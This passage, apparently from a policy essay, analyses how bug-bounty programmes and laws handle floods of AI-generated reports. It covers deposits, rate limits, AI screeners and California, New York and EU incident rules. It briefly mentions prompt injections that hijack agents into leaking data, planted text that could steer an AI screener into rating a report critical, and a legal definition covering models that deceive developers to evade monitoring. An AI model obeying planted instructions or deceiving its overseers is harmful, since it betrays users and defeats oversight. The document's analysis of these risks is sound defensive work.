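| Scope exclusions | Whole kinds of failure | Anyone with a serious case of an excluded kind | Describing the failure as something else |
| Full closure | Everything | Everyone | Private email, publication |

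### Required evidence

GitHub now treats a report as incomplete if it describes what an attacker could do without demonstrating it. Mozilla also raised its standards in March 2026, according to its *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026*. Such standards are the easiest kind of control to defend because they apply to the report rather than the person submitting it. Reports that meet them also take less work to review.

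Apple has a particularly good intake control. For some kinds of flaw, it hides a value, called a Target Flag, that a researcher can obtain only by breaking a specific protection. The researcher submits the flag along with a demonstration of how they captured it. A language model can easily invent a crash log but can't guess the flag. Because these reports are quicker to verify, Apple pays for them before it has fixed the flaw.

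An AI company could put a secret code in a test mailbox and invite researchers to make its agent reveal the code. A program could check each submitted code in seconds, so reviewers would need to look only at reports with the right one. This would work for hijacked agents and leaks of private data, but not for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, because there would be no secret code to submit.

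A strict requirement for proof is unfair to somebody whose agent has deleted the wrong files, because they may not know how to make it happen again. A company that keeps logs could accept a session identifier in place of a demonstration. It could reasonably ask for more from a researcher who claims that an attacker *could* cause such a failure, since there may be no log of it.

Some projects also ask whether the reporter used AI. Curl introduced this question in May 2025, in an announcement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models. Reporters who answered yes could expect follow-up questions testing whether they understood their own report. The policy of the web framework Django, which Willison quoted that July, goes further and requires people to say which tools they used and for what. Asking about AI use may have been useful when almost all AI-assisted reports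 were bad, but by 2026 Stenberg was writing that "almost every security report now uses AI" and that most were very good. GitHub's approach has held up better because it accepts any tool as long as a person has validated the result.

### Identity checks and reputation

HackerOne now requires people to prove their identity before they submit to a bounty, but not before they submit to an unpaid disclosure programme. This division is sensible because a company usually has to know whom it is paying. Apple's *Terms and Conditions*, for example, say that it may not pay people on US sanctions lists. But a contractor who reports that an AI company is hiding a dangerous failure might lose their job if the company learned their name, and may be happy to give up the reward. If the company's only channel is a paid bounty with identity checks, the contractor cannot use it to report the failure anonymously.

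Identity checks also make other penalties more effective. Stenberg complained in 2025 that lowering a new HackerOne user's reputation was mostly pointless, because the user could open another account the following week. Opening a new account is harder when it requires an identity document, though a verified person can still send nonsense under their own name.

HackerOne's main reputation score, Signal, reflects how programmes have judged a person's reports. A programme can set a minimum score. The JavaScript project Node.js chose 1.0 after receiving more than 30 reports in a month over the winter holidays. HackerOne describes a threshold above 3.0 as very restrictive, because only a minority of active researchers reach it.

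People below the threshold can still submit a few *trial reports*. According to HackerOne's documentation, everyone gets three, while GitHub says up to four. Once someone has used them all, HackerOne can suspend their access for up to 90 days to programmes whose threshold they don't meet. If each of a newcomer's reports has a 30% chance of being valid, there is about a 34% chance that all three will be invalid.

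Trial reports solve much of the problem for occasional reporters. A doctor who notices that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose has no record in software security, but she needs only one report. They work less well for a beginner trying to make a career of finding flaws, because each submission to a programme whose threshold they don't meet uses up a trial report. As more programmes raise their thresholds, the beginner's three trial reports must cover more programmes. A company can see that its own queue has shrunk, but it can't see the flaws that went unreported because beginners had used their trial reports elsewhere.

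A reputation score also has to measure whether someone can find real failures. The bounty platform HackenProof says people can earn reputation points by submitting valid reports elsewhere, but also by completing their profile and being active on the site. Completing a profile is poor evidence that someone can tell a real flaw from an invented one. Even an accurate score for finding software flaws may be a poor guide to who can find failures in a model. For example, the policy worker at DEF CON who noticed the false claim about legal advice might well have had no Signal score.

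### Rate limits and Apple's cap

In August 2026 Apple confirmed that it had limited the number of reports a researcher could have open at once. 9to5Mac reports that researchers who reach the limit face a 30-day cooling-off period. The Financial Times learned of the limit from Bynario, a security start-up that had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in macOS in three weeks.

According to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026), Bynario found a flaw that could have given an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac, but couldn't report it because it had reached Apple's submission limit. Bynario had sent Apple eight reports in 2025 and five in 2026. Apple had fixed at least one of the flaws reported in 2025, so the limit blocked a company that had already sent a valid report.

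According to 9to5Mac, Apple told the Financial Times that researchers "can easily request an increase to that limit at any time". Yet Apple contacted Bynario about the flaw only after the newspaper had taken an interest. In *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*, Ticong (2026) notes the concern that such limits will delay credible reports.

Another problem with a cap on open reports is that it becomes stricter when the company is slow. If somebody may have five reports open and the company takes 90 days to close each one, they can send about 20 reports a year. If the company takes 180 days, they can send only about ten, although their reports are no worse. A limit on new reports per month wouldn't have this effect.

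Rate limits also do little when bad reports come from many people. They stop one person from sending fifty, but curl's experience was closer to fifty people sending one each. The limits are most useful against automated tools that generate many variations on one finding. When the finding is a hijacked agent, a company could count all the variations as one report. It could also let researchers who have reached the limit withdraw a minor finding to make room for a serious one. Bynario could then have reported its most dangerous bug without waiting for permission.

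### Fees and deposits

In 2025, Stenberg considered charging people to submit reports to curl. He thought a fee would probably slow bad reporters down considerably, but it seemed hostile to him for a project that wants to be as open as possible. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting it, and he said that "managing money is painful". Commenters on his post raised other objections, including that a fee might encourage reporters to publish a flaw or sell it to criminals instead.

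Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, charges researchers to submit a report by requiring them to "burn", or permanently destroy, a small amount of the currency. According to its bounty form, Ethereum gives no refunds, even for valid reports, and will discard, without reply, any report that lacks a clear demonstration. But because nobody receives the money, nobody at Ethereum gains from rejecting a report. Researchers can also pay without identifying themselves to a bank.

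The best reply to Stenberg's objections is a deposit that honest reporters get back. On some bounties run by the security platform Cantina, researchers must keep a minimum balance in their account, such as $100. In *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, Cantina promises to return the deposit if the report is valid or is a legitimate attempt that turns out to be wrong. Researchers lose it for spam, low-effort or AI-generated reports, and deliberately exaggerating the severity of a minor flaw. HackenProof is less generous to people who make honest mistakes, and in programmes that charge a fee, it refunds the fee for reports that earn a bounty and for duplicates of valid reports.

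The figures from curl show how a deposit might work. A report with a 1% chance of earning the average reward of $1,150 has an expected value of $11.50 to its sender. Adding a 99% chance of losing a $20 deposit lowers that to about −$8. A careful researcher whose reports are right half the time still expects to earn $575 per report, because they get the deposit back whether or not the report is valid.

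But a deposit that deters people from chasing small rewards may not deter them from chasing large ones. A report with a 1% chance of winning Anthropic's top prize of $35,000 would be worth $350 on average, so a $100 deposit would still leave an expected profit of about $250. The deposit would have to exceed $350 to remove the profit, and many students and researchers in poorer countries couldn't afford to lock up that much. Invented reports probably have far less than a 1% chance of succeeding, though, so a smaller deposit might be enough.

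Cantina's rules also require someone to decide which failed reports were honest. "AI-generated" is a bad criterion because many good researchers now use AI to write their reports, especially if English isn't their first language. Under a fairer rule, researchers would lose the deposit only if their evidence was false, for instance if they reported an email that the agent never sent, according to its logs. The company shouldn't keep the money, because it would then profit from calling honest mistakes spam.

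Deposits don't suit an unpaid channel. Someone who reports that a chatbot encouraged a friend to stop taking medication expects nothing in return, so even a refundable deposit is only a nuisance. Cantina also requires payment in a digital currency, which most people don't have and won't buy to help an AI company. A deposit could be justified for a paid bounty that receives many bad reports, if people who give up the reward can send the same finding without one. One of Stenberg's commenters suggested almost exactly this, with a box to tick for reporters who wanted to be paid.

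### AI screening

Between July and September 2026, HackerOne increased its use of AI agents that automatically close what it considers clear spam, duplicates and merely informative reports. It had earlier introduced a system that moves the most critical reports to the front of the queue. Apple still relies mainly on people to check reports but has begun using AI to sort them, according to MacRumors.

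A screener can look very accurate and still lose a large share of valid reports. Suppose it closes 70 of the 100 weekly reports, and 99% of those closures are correct. It would still close an average of 0.7 valid reports a week, which is 14% of the total if only five were valid. The company would save $21,000 a week in reviews, so by the cost test the screener is justified if a lost valid report costs less than $30,000. A platform that wanted to show that its screener was safe would therefore have to publish the share of valid reports it closed, because overall accuracy is a poor measure of this.

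Ranking reports is safer than closing them as long as reviewers eventually read the whole list. If they don't, the reports at the bottom are effectively rejected. Relying on reporters' own descriptions of severity would also encourage them to exaggerate.

Anthropic's scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl in November 2026, but the maintainers accepted only five as such. A similar model used to screen incoming reports might therefore let too many through, which would waste reviewers' time but lose few valid reports. Other models, or the same model with other instructions, could easily reject too many valid reports instead.

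Reports of AI failures pose two extra problems for an AI screener. A report of a prompt injection has to include the planted text, and the screener might follow it too. A dishonest reporter could also add an instruction to rate the report as critical. The second problem is that the screener may share the fault being reported. If a model gives a dangerous answer because it fails to recognise the danger, the same model, used as the screener, may find nothing wrong with that answer.

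A company can avoid some of this by having AI try to reproduce the reported failure instead of judging how convincing the report sounds. An agent could rebuild the web page described in a report, run the attack fifty times in an isolated test account and record how often an email went out. If the attack worked, a person would review it. If it never worked, the company would have a rough upper limit on how often the failure occurs under those conditions. The computing time would probably cost much less than the $300 for a human review. For complaints about bias or harmful advice, where someone has to judge the answers, an AI screener could look for duplicates and missing information but shouldn't close reports by itself.

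### Bans

In its May 2025 announcement, curl also said it would instantly ban anyone whose report the maintainers considered AI slop. Stenberg wrote that they had "not seen a single valid security report done with AI help". Within a year the tools had improved so much that some of the banned reporters could probably have sent useful reports. A permanent ban is hard to justify when the quality of a person's reports depends on software that changes every few months.

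Apple's penalties are better designed. Apple may stop processing a person's reports for 180 days if they repeatedly send ineligible ones, and may permanently remove anyone it pauses more than twice. During a pause, it still processes reports with proof, either a captured Target Flag or a complete working demonstration on a virtual copy of iOS or macOS.

Permanent bans make more sense for dishonesty than for incompetence. HackerOne's *Misconduct* lists extortion, including demands for payment in exchange for details of a flaw, among the reasons for a ban from its whole platform. Even then, a company would be unwise to ignore convincing evidence of a flaw just because it dislikes the sender, since it can fix the flaw and still refuse to pay them.

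### Invitation-only programmes

AI companies use invitations to protect dangerous information as well as to save review time. GitHub's reasons are mainly about quality. In July, GitHub (2026) announced a permanent private programme for researchers who have found at least one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity flaws. It cut rewards in the public programme so that it could give more attention to the private one.

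| Severity | Public reward | Private reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

This gives people a reason to send better reports, and the requirements are public, so nobody needs to know an employee to get in. But a newcomer is paid only a third of what a member would receive for their first critical flaw. Someone who had found a critical flaw and two high-severity ones could gain $20,000 or more by reporting the high-severity ones first and holding back the critical one until they had qualified. GitHub could prevent this by paying the private rate for the finding that qualifies someone.

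A private programme loses few reports as long as the public channel stays open. Without a public channel, almost every valid report from a stranger would be lost. Under the cost test, that loss is justified only if such reports are nearly worthless or extraordinarily expensive to review. It is hard to imagine either being true of a product with millions of users.

### Scope exclusions

A scope exclusion stops good and bad reports of the same kind equally, but people can read it before they spend time on a report. If the excluded failures are harmless, such as a user getting a chatbot to swear, the company loses almost nothing.

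GitHub's exclusions are more questionable. It holds the user responsible for a prompt injection if the planted text was in content "the user chose to feed to an AI tool". The reasoning comes from ordinary software, where a programmer who downloads a repository and runs its scripts has decided to trust it. GitHub hosts more than 600 million repositories and can't reasonably pay for every malicious one that somebody finds.

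Asking an AI tool to read a file is different from running the file, and people often ask because they want to know whether it is safe. A user who asks her agent to summarise a web page has chosen the page, but she hasn't agreed to let its author use her mailbox. GitHub's rule would exclude many of the attacks that worked in the prompt injection competition if it were applied to agents in general. Some of these might still qualify, because GitHub wants reports of attacks that get past one of its security controls without the user having to trust malicious content.

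A company could use a narrower exclusion based on what a planted instruction causes. It could reject reports of instructions that only make a summary inaccurate, but accept reports of those that make an agent send, delete or buy something without permission. This would still exclude most trivial reports while accepting those that engineers can usually act on.

### Full closure

Closing a reporting channel stops valid reports along with invalid ones. If a channel receives 100 reports a week and five are valid, closing it would save $30,000 a week in reviews, which would be worthwhile only if each lost valid report cost less than $6,000 on average. If 40 were valid, the limit would be $750. By this test, permanent closure is almost never justified for software that many people rely on.

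A short closure may be justified because it delays most reports without losing them. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports in July. The project paused its HackerOne form and reopened it on 3 August. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) described the result as "fine". He ignored the one report someone emailed him during the break. The maintainers rested, worked on new features and improved the documentation, and nobody complained to him.

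He said he didn't yet know whether attackers had taken advantage of the month-long break, though he would have been surprised. The rules for organisations that assign numbers in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities also require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws. Curl is one of these organisations and had decided to risk missing that deadline. No such emergency arose, but one month is weak evidence about rare events. The case for the break rested mainly on the maintainers' health, because a project loses its ability to fix flaws at all if its exhausted volunteers leave.

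Decred, another cryptocurrency project, suspended its bounty on 17 May and said in *Bounty Program Hiatus* (2026) that it wouldn't resume until it had protection against spam. Unlike Google, Decred gave no date for further news, so a researcher who has found a flaw can't tell whether to wait, publish it or give up.

An AI company with paid staff has a much weaker case for closing to reports than curl did. It can rotate the people who read them, and its users would keep using the same models while the form was closed. If its reviewers can't keep up, it could stop accepting reports of minor failures for a month and keep reading those with proof of serious harm.

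## How to keep a channel open while controls apply

A company that needs to restrict its reporting programme should pay less, respond more slowly or review fewer reports from each person before it stops anyone from reporting. The company can still return to a report from a researcher who earned nothing or waited six weeks. If it blocks her from reporting, it loses the information and has no report to consult when it later checks whether blocking her was a mistake.

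The design below follows this principle. The examples assume a company that receives 100 reports a week, accepts five as valid and spends about three hours, or $300, on each full review.

### An open form and a paid track

The company should keep one unpaid reporting form open to everyone, without requiring an account, a fee, a reputation score or proof of identity. The form needs fields only for what happened, in which product and when, plus an optional field for a session identifier. A user whose agent deleted the wrong files could use it, and so could a contractor who can't risk being named. A receipt number would let an anonymous reporter check on progress and answer questions.

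Spammers could flood the form, though they would earn nothing. The company can group near-identical reports and give low priority to those with no checkable details. A more serious danger is that the company doesn't read the reports, since it has promised nobody any money. This can be worse than having no form, because people who submit reports believe they have warned the company and don't try anywhere else.

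Reporters who want a reward should meet stricter conditions, such as a working demonstration, a verified identity and, if bad reports are very common, a refundable deposit. This protects reviewers from people who send guesses in the hope of a prize. But someone could avoid the conditions by sending a hundred guesses through the unpaid track and then asking for payment for whichever one was right. The company should therefore let reporters move a report to the paid track only before it has decided whether the report is valid. Reporters should choose the track themselves, because the company could otherwise save money by treating good paid reports as unpaid ones.

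### Claims of severe harm

If 240 reports are waiting and reviewers can read 40 a week, a new report will wait six weeks. Someone who notices an agent sending customers' money to a stranger needs a faster way to report it.

Most people will tick a box marked "severe" on a report form, so the company would do better to ask whether anyone has been hurt or lost money, whether the problem is still happening, and which feature could be switched off to stop it. A trained member of staff could then spend ten minutes on each urgent claim. Even if 60 of the 100 weekly reporters claimed severe harm, these first checks would take ten hours, compared with 180 hours for full reviews. Claims that don't seem urgent would join the ordinary queue instead of being closed, because ten minutes is too short to reject a badly explained report.

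People who abuse the fast route should lose access to it for perhaps 90 days but keep access to the ordinary form. The company should impose this penalty only when the stated facts were false, for example when a reporter invented a financial loss. A frightened user who overestimates a real danger has done nothing wrong. The company can't suspend an anonymous abuser, so it could ask anonymous reporters for at least one detail it can check before it moves their report forward.

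### Slowing reporters without silencing them

In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg listed the features curl wanted in a reporting system, including optional limits on how often people can submit and how new their accounts can be. Both limits are reasonable on a paid track. On the open form, a minimum account age would turn away someone who has just found a failure and has no reason to come back once their account is old enough.

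A rate limit should delay extra reports instead of refusing them. Suppose a company reviews two reports a week from each person, and a researcher with an AI tool sends 50. The last would wait about 25 weeks, but the company would have all of them, and the researcher could put the most dangerous flaws first. Apple's cap, by contrast, stopped Bynario from reporting a serious flaw.

Researchers could abuse a waiting list by submitting empty reports to claim they were first. The company can prevent this by dating each claim from when the report contains the required evidence. Some people will open extra accounts to get around the limit. Identity checks make this harder on the paid track, and people would gain little from doing it on the open form.

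### Reasons for rejection

A reporter who tested the wrong version of a model can correct the mistake only if the company explains what went wrong. The company could do this by choosing a reason from a short list and adding one specific detail.

| Reason | What the company should add |
|---|---|
| Could not reproduce | Number of attempts, and the version and set-up tested |
| Duplicate | Date of the earlier report, and whether the earlier fix still works |
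| Out of scope | The rule that excludes it, and who does handle such failures |
| Too little harm | What evidence would change the decision |
| Another company's product | That company's name and reporting address |

For duplicates, a reviewer should rerun the new report's example before closing it, in case the old repair has stopped working.

Explanations can also help dishonest people. Spammers may learn to write more convincing reports, and some reporters will use a language model to argue indefinitely. The company can keep its reasons short and end the correspondence after one appeal. It also has to be careful with reports of jailbreaks for biological weapons. Telling a reporter that the model's answer was harmless because it got a particular step wrong would help an attacker correct that step.

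curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* commits the project to publishing every report once the team has handled it, including the invalid ones. Anyone can then judge whether the team was fair. An AI company couldn't publish everything, because some reports contain private conversations or working jailbreaks. It could publish a random selection of rejected reports with the sensitive parts removed, which would be harder to manipulate than a selection chosen by the company.

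### One appeal

An appeal protects a reporter from one reviewer's mistake if a different reviewer decides it. The second reviewer should read the report before reading the original decision, because it is easy to agree with a colleague's reasoning once you have seen it.

Appealing takes very little effort, so many people with bad reports will appeal. If everyone did, the company would have 95 extra reviews a week, almost doubling its work. It can reasonably allow one appeal per report and require the reporter to identify an error or add evidence. If ten people a week met this condition, their appeals would cost the company about $3,000 a week.

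A second employee is less useful in disputes about scope because they will apply the same rules. The independent panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed would suit these disputes better. For minor flaws, the public objections that Stenberg invites provide outside review with less effort, and they can keep a correct report from being dismissed even if its sender has lost interest.

### Pauses

If reviewers still can't keep up, the company should pause the paid track first and then reports of minor failures. It should keep the route for reporting severe harm open throughout. Any pause should have a published end date, as curl's did in July.

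The company should also give an alternative address, and someone has to read what arrives there. An ordinary mailbox may not be enough; curl, for example, never accepts reports by email because the team loses track of them. A company could instead arrange in advance for an outside coordinator to receive urgent reports.

A company could misuse this rule by renewing a pause every month, or by announcing one when embarrassing reports arrive. It should therefore commit to a maximum length, such as 30 days, and publish its reasons for any extension.

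A pause gives tired staff a rest, but it may not save them much work, because reporters may hold their findings until the channel reopens. If everyone did this during a four-week pause, 400 reports would arrive at once, in addition to the usual 100 a week. Reviewers who could handle 120 a week would need 20 weeks to catch up.

### Auditing rejected reports

Successful appeals reveal only the mistakes that somebody was determined enough to contest. To estimate how many others there are, the company should regularly have somebody review a random sample of rejected reports again from the beginning, including reports that an AI screener closed.

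If auditors check 300 rejected reports and find none that were valid, the company can be 95% confident, by the 3/*n* rule, that less than about 1% of its rejections are wrong.

Even a 1% error rate among rejections may be too high. At 100 reports a week, the company accepts 260 a year and rejects 4,940. If 1% of those rejections were wrong, it would lose about 49 valid reports a year, or 16% of all the valid reports it received. It should publish the estimated number of lost reports alongside the percentage.

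Auditors can miss valid reports too, especially if they expect everything in the sample to be worthless. The company can test them by mixing in reports it has already confirmed, without saying which they are. If auditors recognise only 80% of these and find no valid reports in a sample of 300, the upper bound on the true rate of valid reports is about 1.25% instead of 1%.

A single sample across all routes can also hide a problem with one of them. If a tenth of all rejections came through the open form, only about 30 of the 300 sampled would be from that form. Finding no valid reports among those 30 would show only that valid reports probably make up less than 10% of the form's rejections. A company worried about missing valid reports from ordinary users should take a larger sample of their rejected reports.

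To find out whether its controls work, the company could check 300 reports over a year, or about six a week. At $300 each, this would cost $1,800 a week, a modest 6% increase on the $30,000 a week that it spends on first reviews.

The audit can't detect reports that people never sent because a deposit or an identity check put them off. The company could estimate how many reports a deposit prevents by waiving it for a random half of the people who open the paid form. If the exempt group sent noticeably more valid reports, the deposit would be discouraging useful reporters. With only five valid reports a week, the company would need many months to measure a small difference.

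### Figures to publish

Outsiders could use the figures in the table to see whether a programme receives good reports, reads them and makes reasonable decisions. They can't judge this from the number of rewards it has paid.

| Figure | What it reveals | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received, by route | Whether a new control has reduced reporting | Many reports may describe one flaw |
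| Validity rate | How much of the reviewers' time goes on bad reports | It falls if the company defines "valid" more narrowly |
| Time to first human reply | How long a warning may go unread | Automatic replies make it look shorter |
| Reports waiting, and the age of the oldest | Whether the company is ignoring reports without rejecting them | The company may close many just before it publishes |
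| Rejections, by reason | Which rule turns most people away | Vague reasons hide the real one |
| Appeals received and upheld | How often a second reviewer disagrees | Discouraged reporters don't appeal |
| Rejections audited, and valid reports found | Roughly how many good reports the company loses | Auditors may share the reviewers' mistakes |
| Confirmed flaws repaired | Whether reporting leads to improvements | A repair may stop only the reported example |

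A company should publish how many people have waited more than a month for a reply, as well as its average reply time. If it answers 90 people within a day and never answers the other ten, its median reply time is still no more than a day. An acknowledgement should count as a reply only if a person has seen the report, which is the standard in curl's policy.

A company has to record this information from the start. Stenberg complained that GitHub's reporting system had no labels, so the team couldn't mark reports as AI slop and count them later.

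Few AI companies publish even basic information about their failures. CalMatters (2025) reported in December that only three of the 13 companies a Stanford group studied regularly produced incident reports.

### When a company does not answer

Suppose the researcher whose agent forwarded an email reports the failure to the developer and hears nothing. After a reminder and a couple of weeks' silence, she could reasonably take the report to somebody else. The best recipient depends on whether she wants help contacting the company or wants the public to know about the failure. The table uses the survey by Longpre and colleagues.

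| Recipient | What its form covers | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with other organisations | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | No | Yes | No |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | Yes | No | Yes |
| AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities and hazards | No | No | Yes |

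CERT/CC would best suit someone who has found a flaw in an AI agent, because an attacker could exploit the flaw and other companies' agents may share it. The AI Incident Database would better suit a patient who has received dangerous advice from a chatbot, since there may be no attacker and nothing that a security team would recognise as a vulnerability. Publication there would warn other people, but the patient might still have to contact the developer herself. She could also use FLARE-AI to send one report to several recipients.

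None of these organisations can force a company to repair its model. They also help only people who know about them, and Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't. A company could easily deal with this by naming a suitable outside recipient whenever it acknowledges or rejects a report.

### What the laws require

Public authorities have powers that coordinators lack, but most of the new laws concern what companies must report to the authorities. These duties don't give outsiders any right to an answer. The table compares the duties with what the laws offer outsiders. Its sources are LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) for California, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) for New York and the text of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act on EUR-Lex.

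| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | What outsiders may do | What the authority must do with an outsider's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Report the same incidents | Nothing; it "may review" the report |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Report the same incidents | Nothing; it "may review" the report |
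| EU, AI Act | Serious incidents | Usually 15 days for high-risk systems | Complain that somebody has broken the Act | Take the complaint into account |
| EU, Cyber Resilience Act | Vulnerabilities under active attack and severe security incidents | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details | Report any vulnerability, incident or near miss | Process it, and in urgent cases inform the manufacturer |

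### California and New York

California's Office of Emergency Services already has an online portal where the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, will oversee incident reporting.

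Most of the failures in a bug bounty would not qualify. Both states apply their laws to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and define a critical safety incident in four ways:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" leads to actual harm. The risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, through conduct such as helping to make a biological weapon.
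- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The researcher's forwarded email meets none of these definitions. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons would probably meet one only after someone had used it to cause a disaster. Deception by a model can meet one before anyone is hurt, but it happens mainly inside the company, where outsiders are unlikely to see it.

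Both states require their offices to review reports from developers but let them ignore reports from the public. California's office must produce an annual, anonymised report on incidents it "has reviewed", beginning on 1 January 2027, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. It would not have to count reports from the public that it never reviewed. New York's requirement is worded similarly and begins a year later. Both states also exempt individual incident reports from public-records requests. This helps keep dangerous details secret, but it also prevents outsiders from checking which reports the offices ignored.

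When they release a new frontier model, developers must also publish a way for a "natural person" to communicate with them. Neither state's contact rule requires the developer to reply. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, and up to $3 million for later violations. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates no private right to sue over violations, so a person whose warning the developer ignored could not sue under it.

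Employees have somewhat stronger protection. California bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who report certain dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that companies hired to evaluate models receive no such protection from retaliation. New York's attorney general has invited AI workers and others who know of possible violations to report them through an anonymous whistleblower portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Anonymity may be the only practical protection for an outside tester who fears losing a contract.

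### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the AI Act as an early example of mandatory incident reporting. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply to a provider, it must report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. A single death can count as a serious incident, so the threshold is much lower than California's for catastrophic harm. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

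The code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out the details for companies that choose to sign it. Its deadlines for an initial report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Signatories also agree to help users and other third parties report serious incidents, for instance by telling them about available channels. This commitment doesn't entitle the reporter to a decision or an appeal.

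Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act's rules may complain to a national market authority under Article 85. This right is less useful for reporting a newly discovered failure, because a model can behave badly even when its provider has complied with the Act.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act gives outsiders more, but only for security flaws in products with digital elements, which include hardware and software. Its list of important products includes smart-home assistants and internet-connected toys. A coding agent that people install on their computers would probably count as a product too, but a chatbot available only on a website may fall outside the Act.

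Article 13 requires manufacturers to provide a single, easily found point of contact where users can report vulnerabilities. Users must be able to choose how they communicate, and the manufacturer may not limit them to automated tools, so a company couldn't offer a support chatbot as its only channel. Manufacturers must also have a policy on coordinated disclosure and publish a contact address for vulnerability reports. If they find a vulnerability in a component that somebody else made, they must tell its maker. This could help with flaws that several companies share, provided regulators treat an AI model inside a product as a component.

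Article 15 lets anyone report a vulnerability to a national computer security incident response team or to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The recipient has to process the report, although a national team may deal with companies' mandatory reports first. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the team must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. Reporting a flaw doesn't by itself increase a person's liability. This protection covers only the act of reporting, so a researcher who broke a product's terms of use to find the flaw would still want a safe harbour.

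Companies' reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*), and the reporting platform is running (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The Act applies in full from 11 December 2027 (Wikipedia, *Cyber Resilience Act*). Until then, researchers can't rely on its rules about contact points and outsiders' reports.

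These laws could also give companies a reason not to read their reports promptly. The Cyber Resilience Act's 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware that attackers are exploiting a flaw. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, and New York's 72 hours can start once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A company that leaves a warning unopened for a month might argue that it knew nothing until then. Legislators could prevent this by starting the reporting period a few days after a credible report arrives, whether or not anyone at the company has read it.
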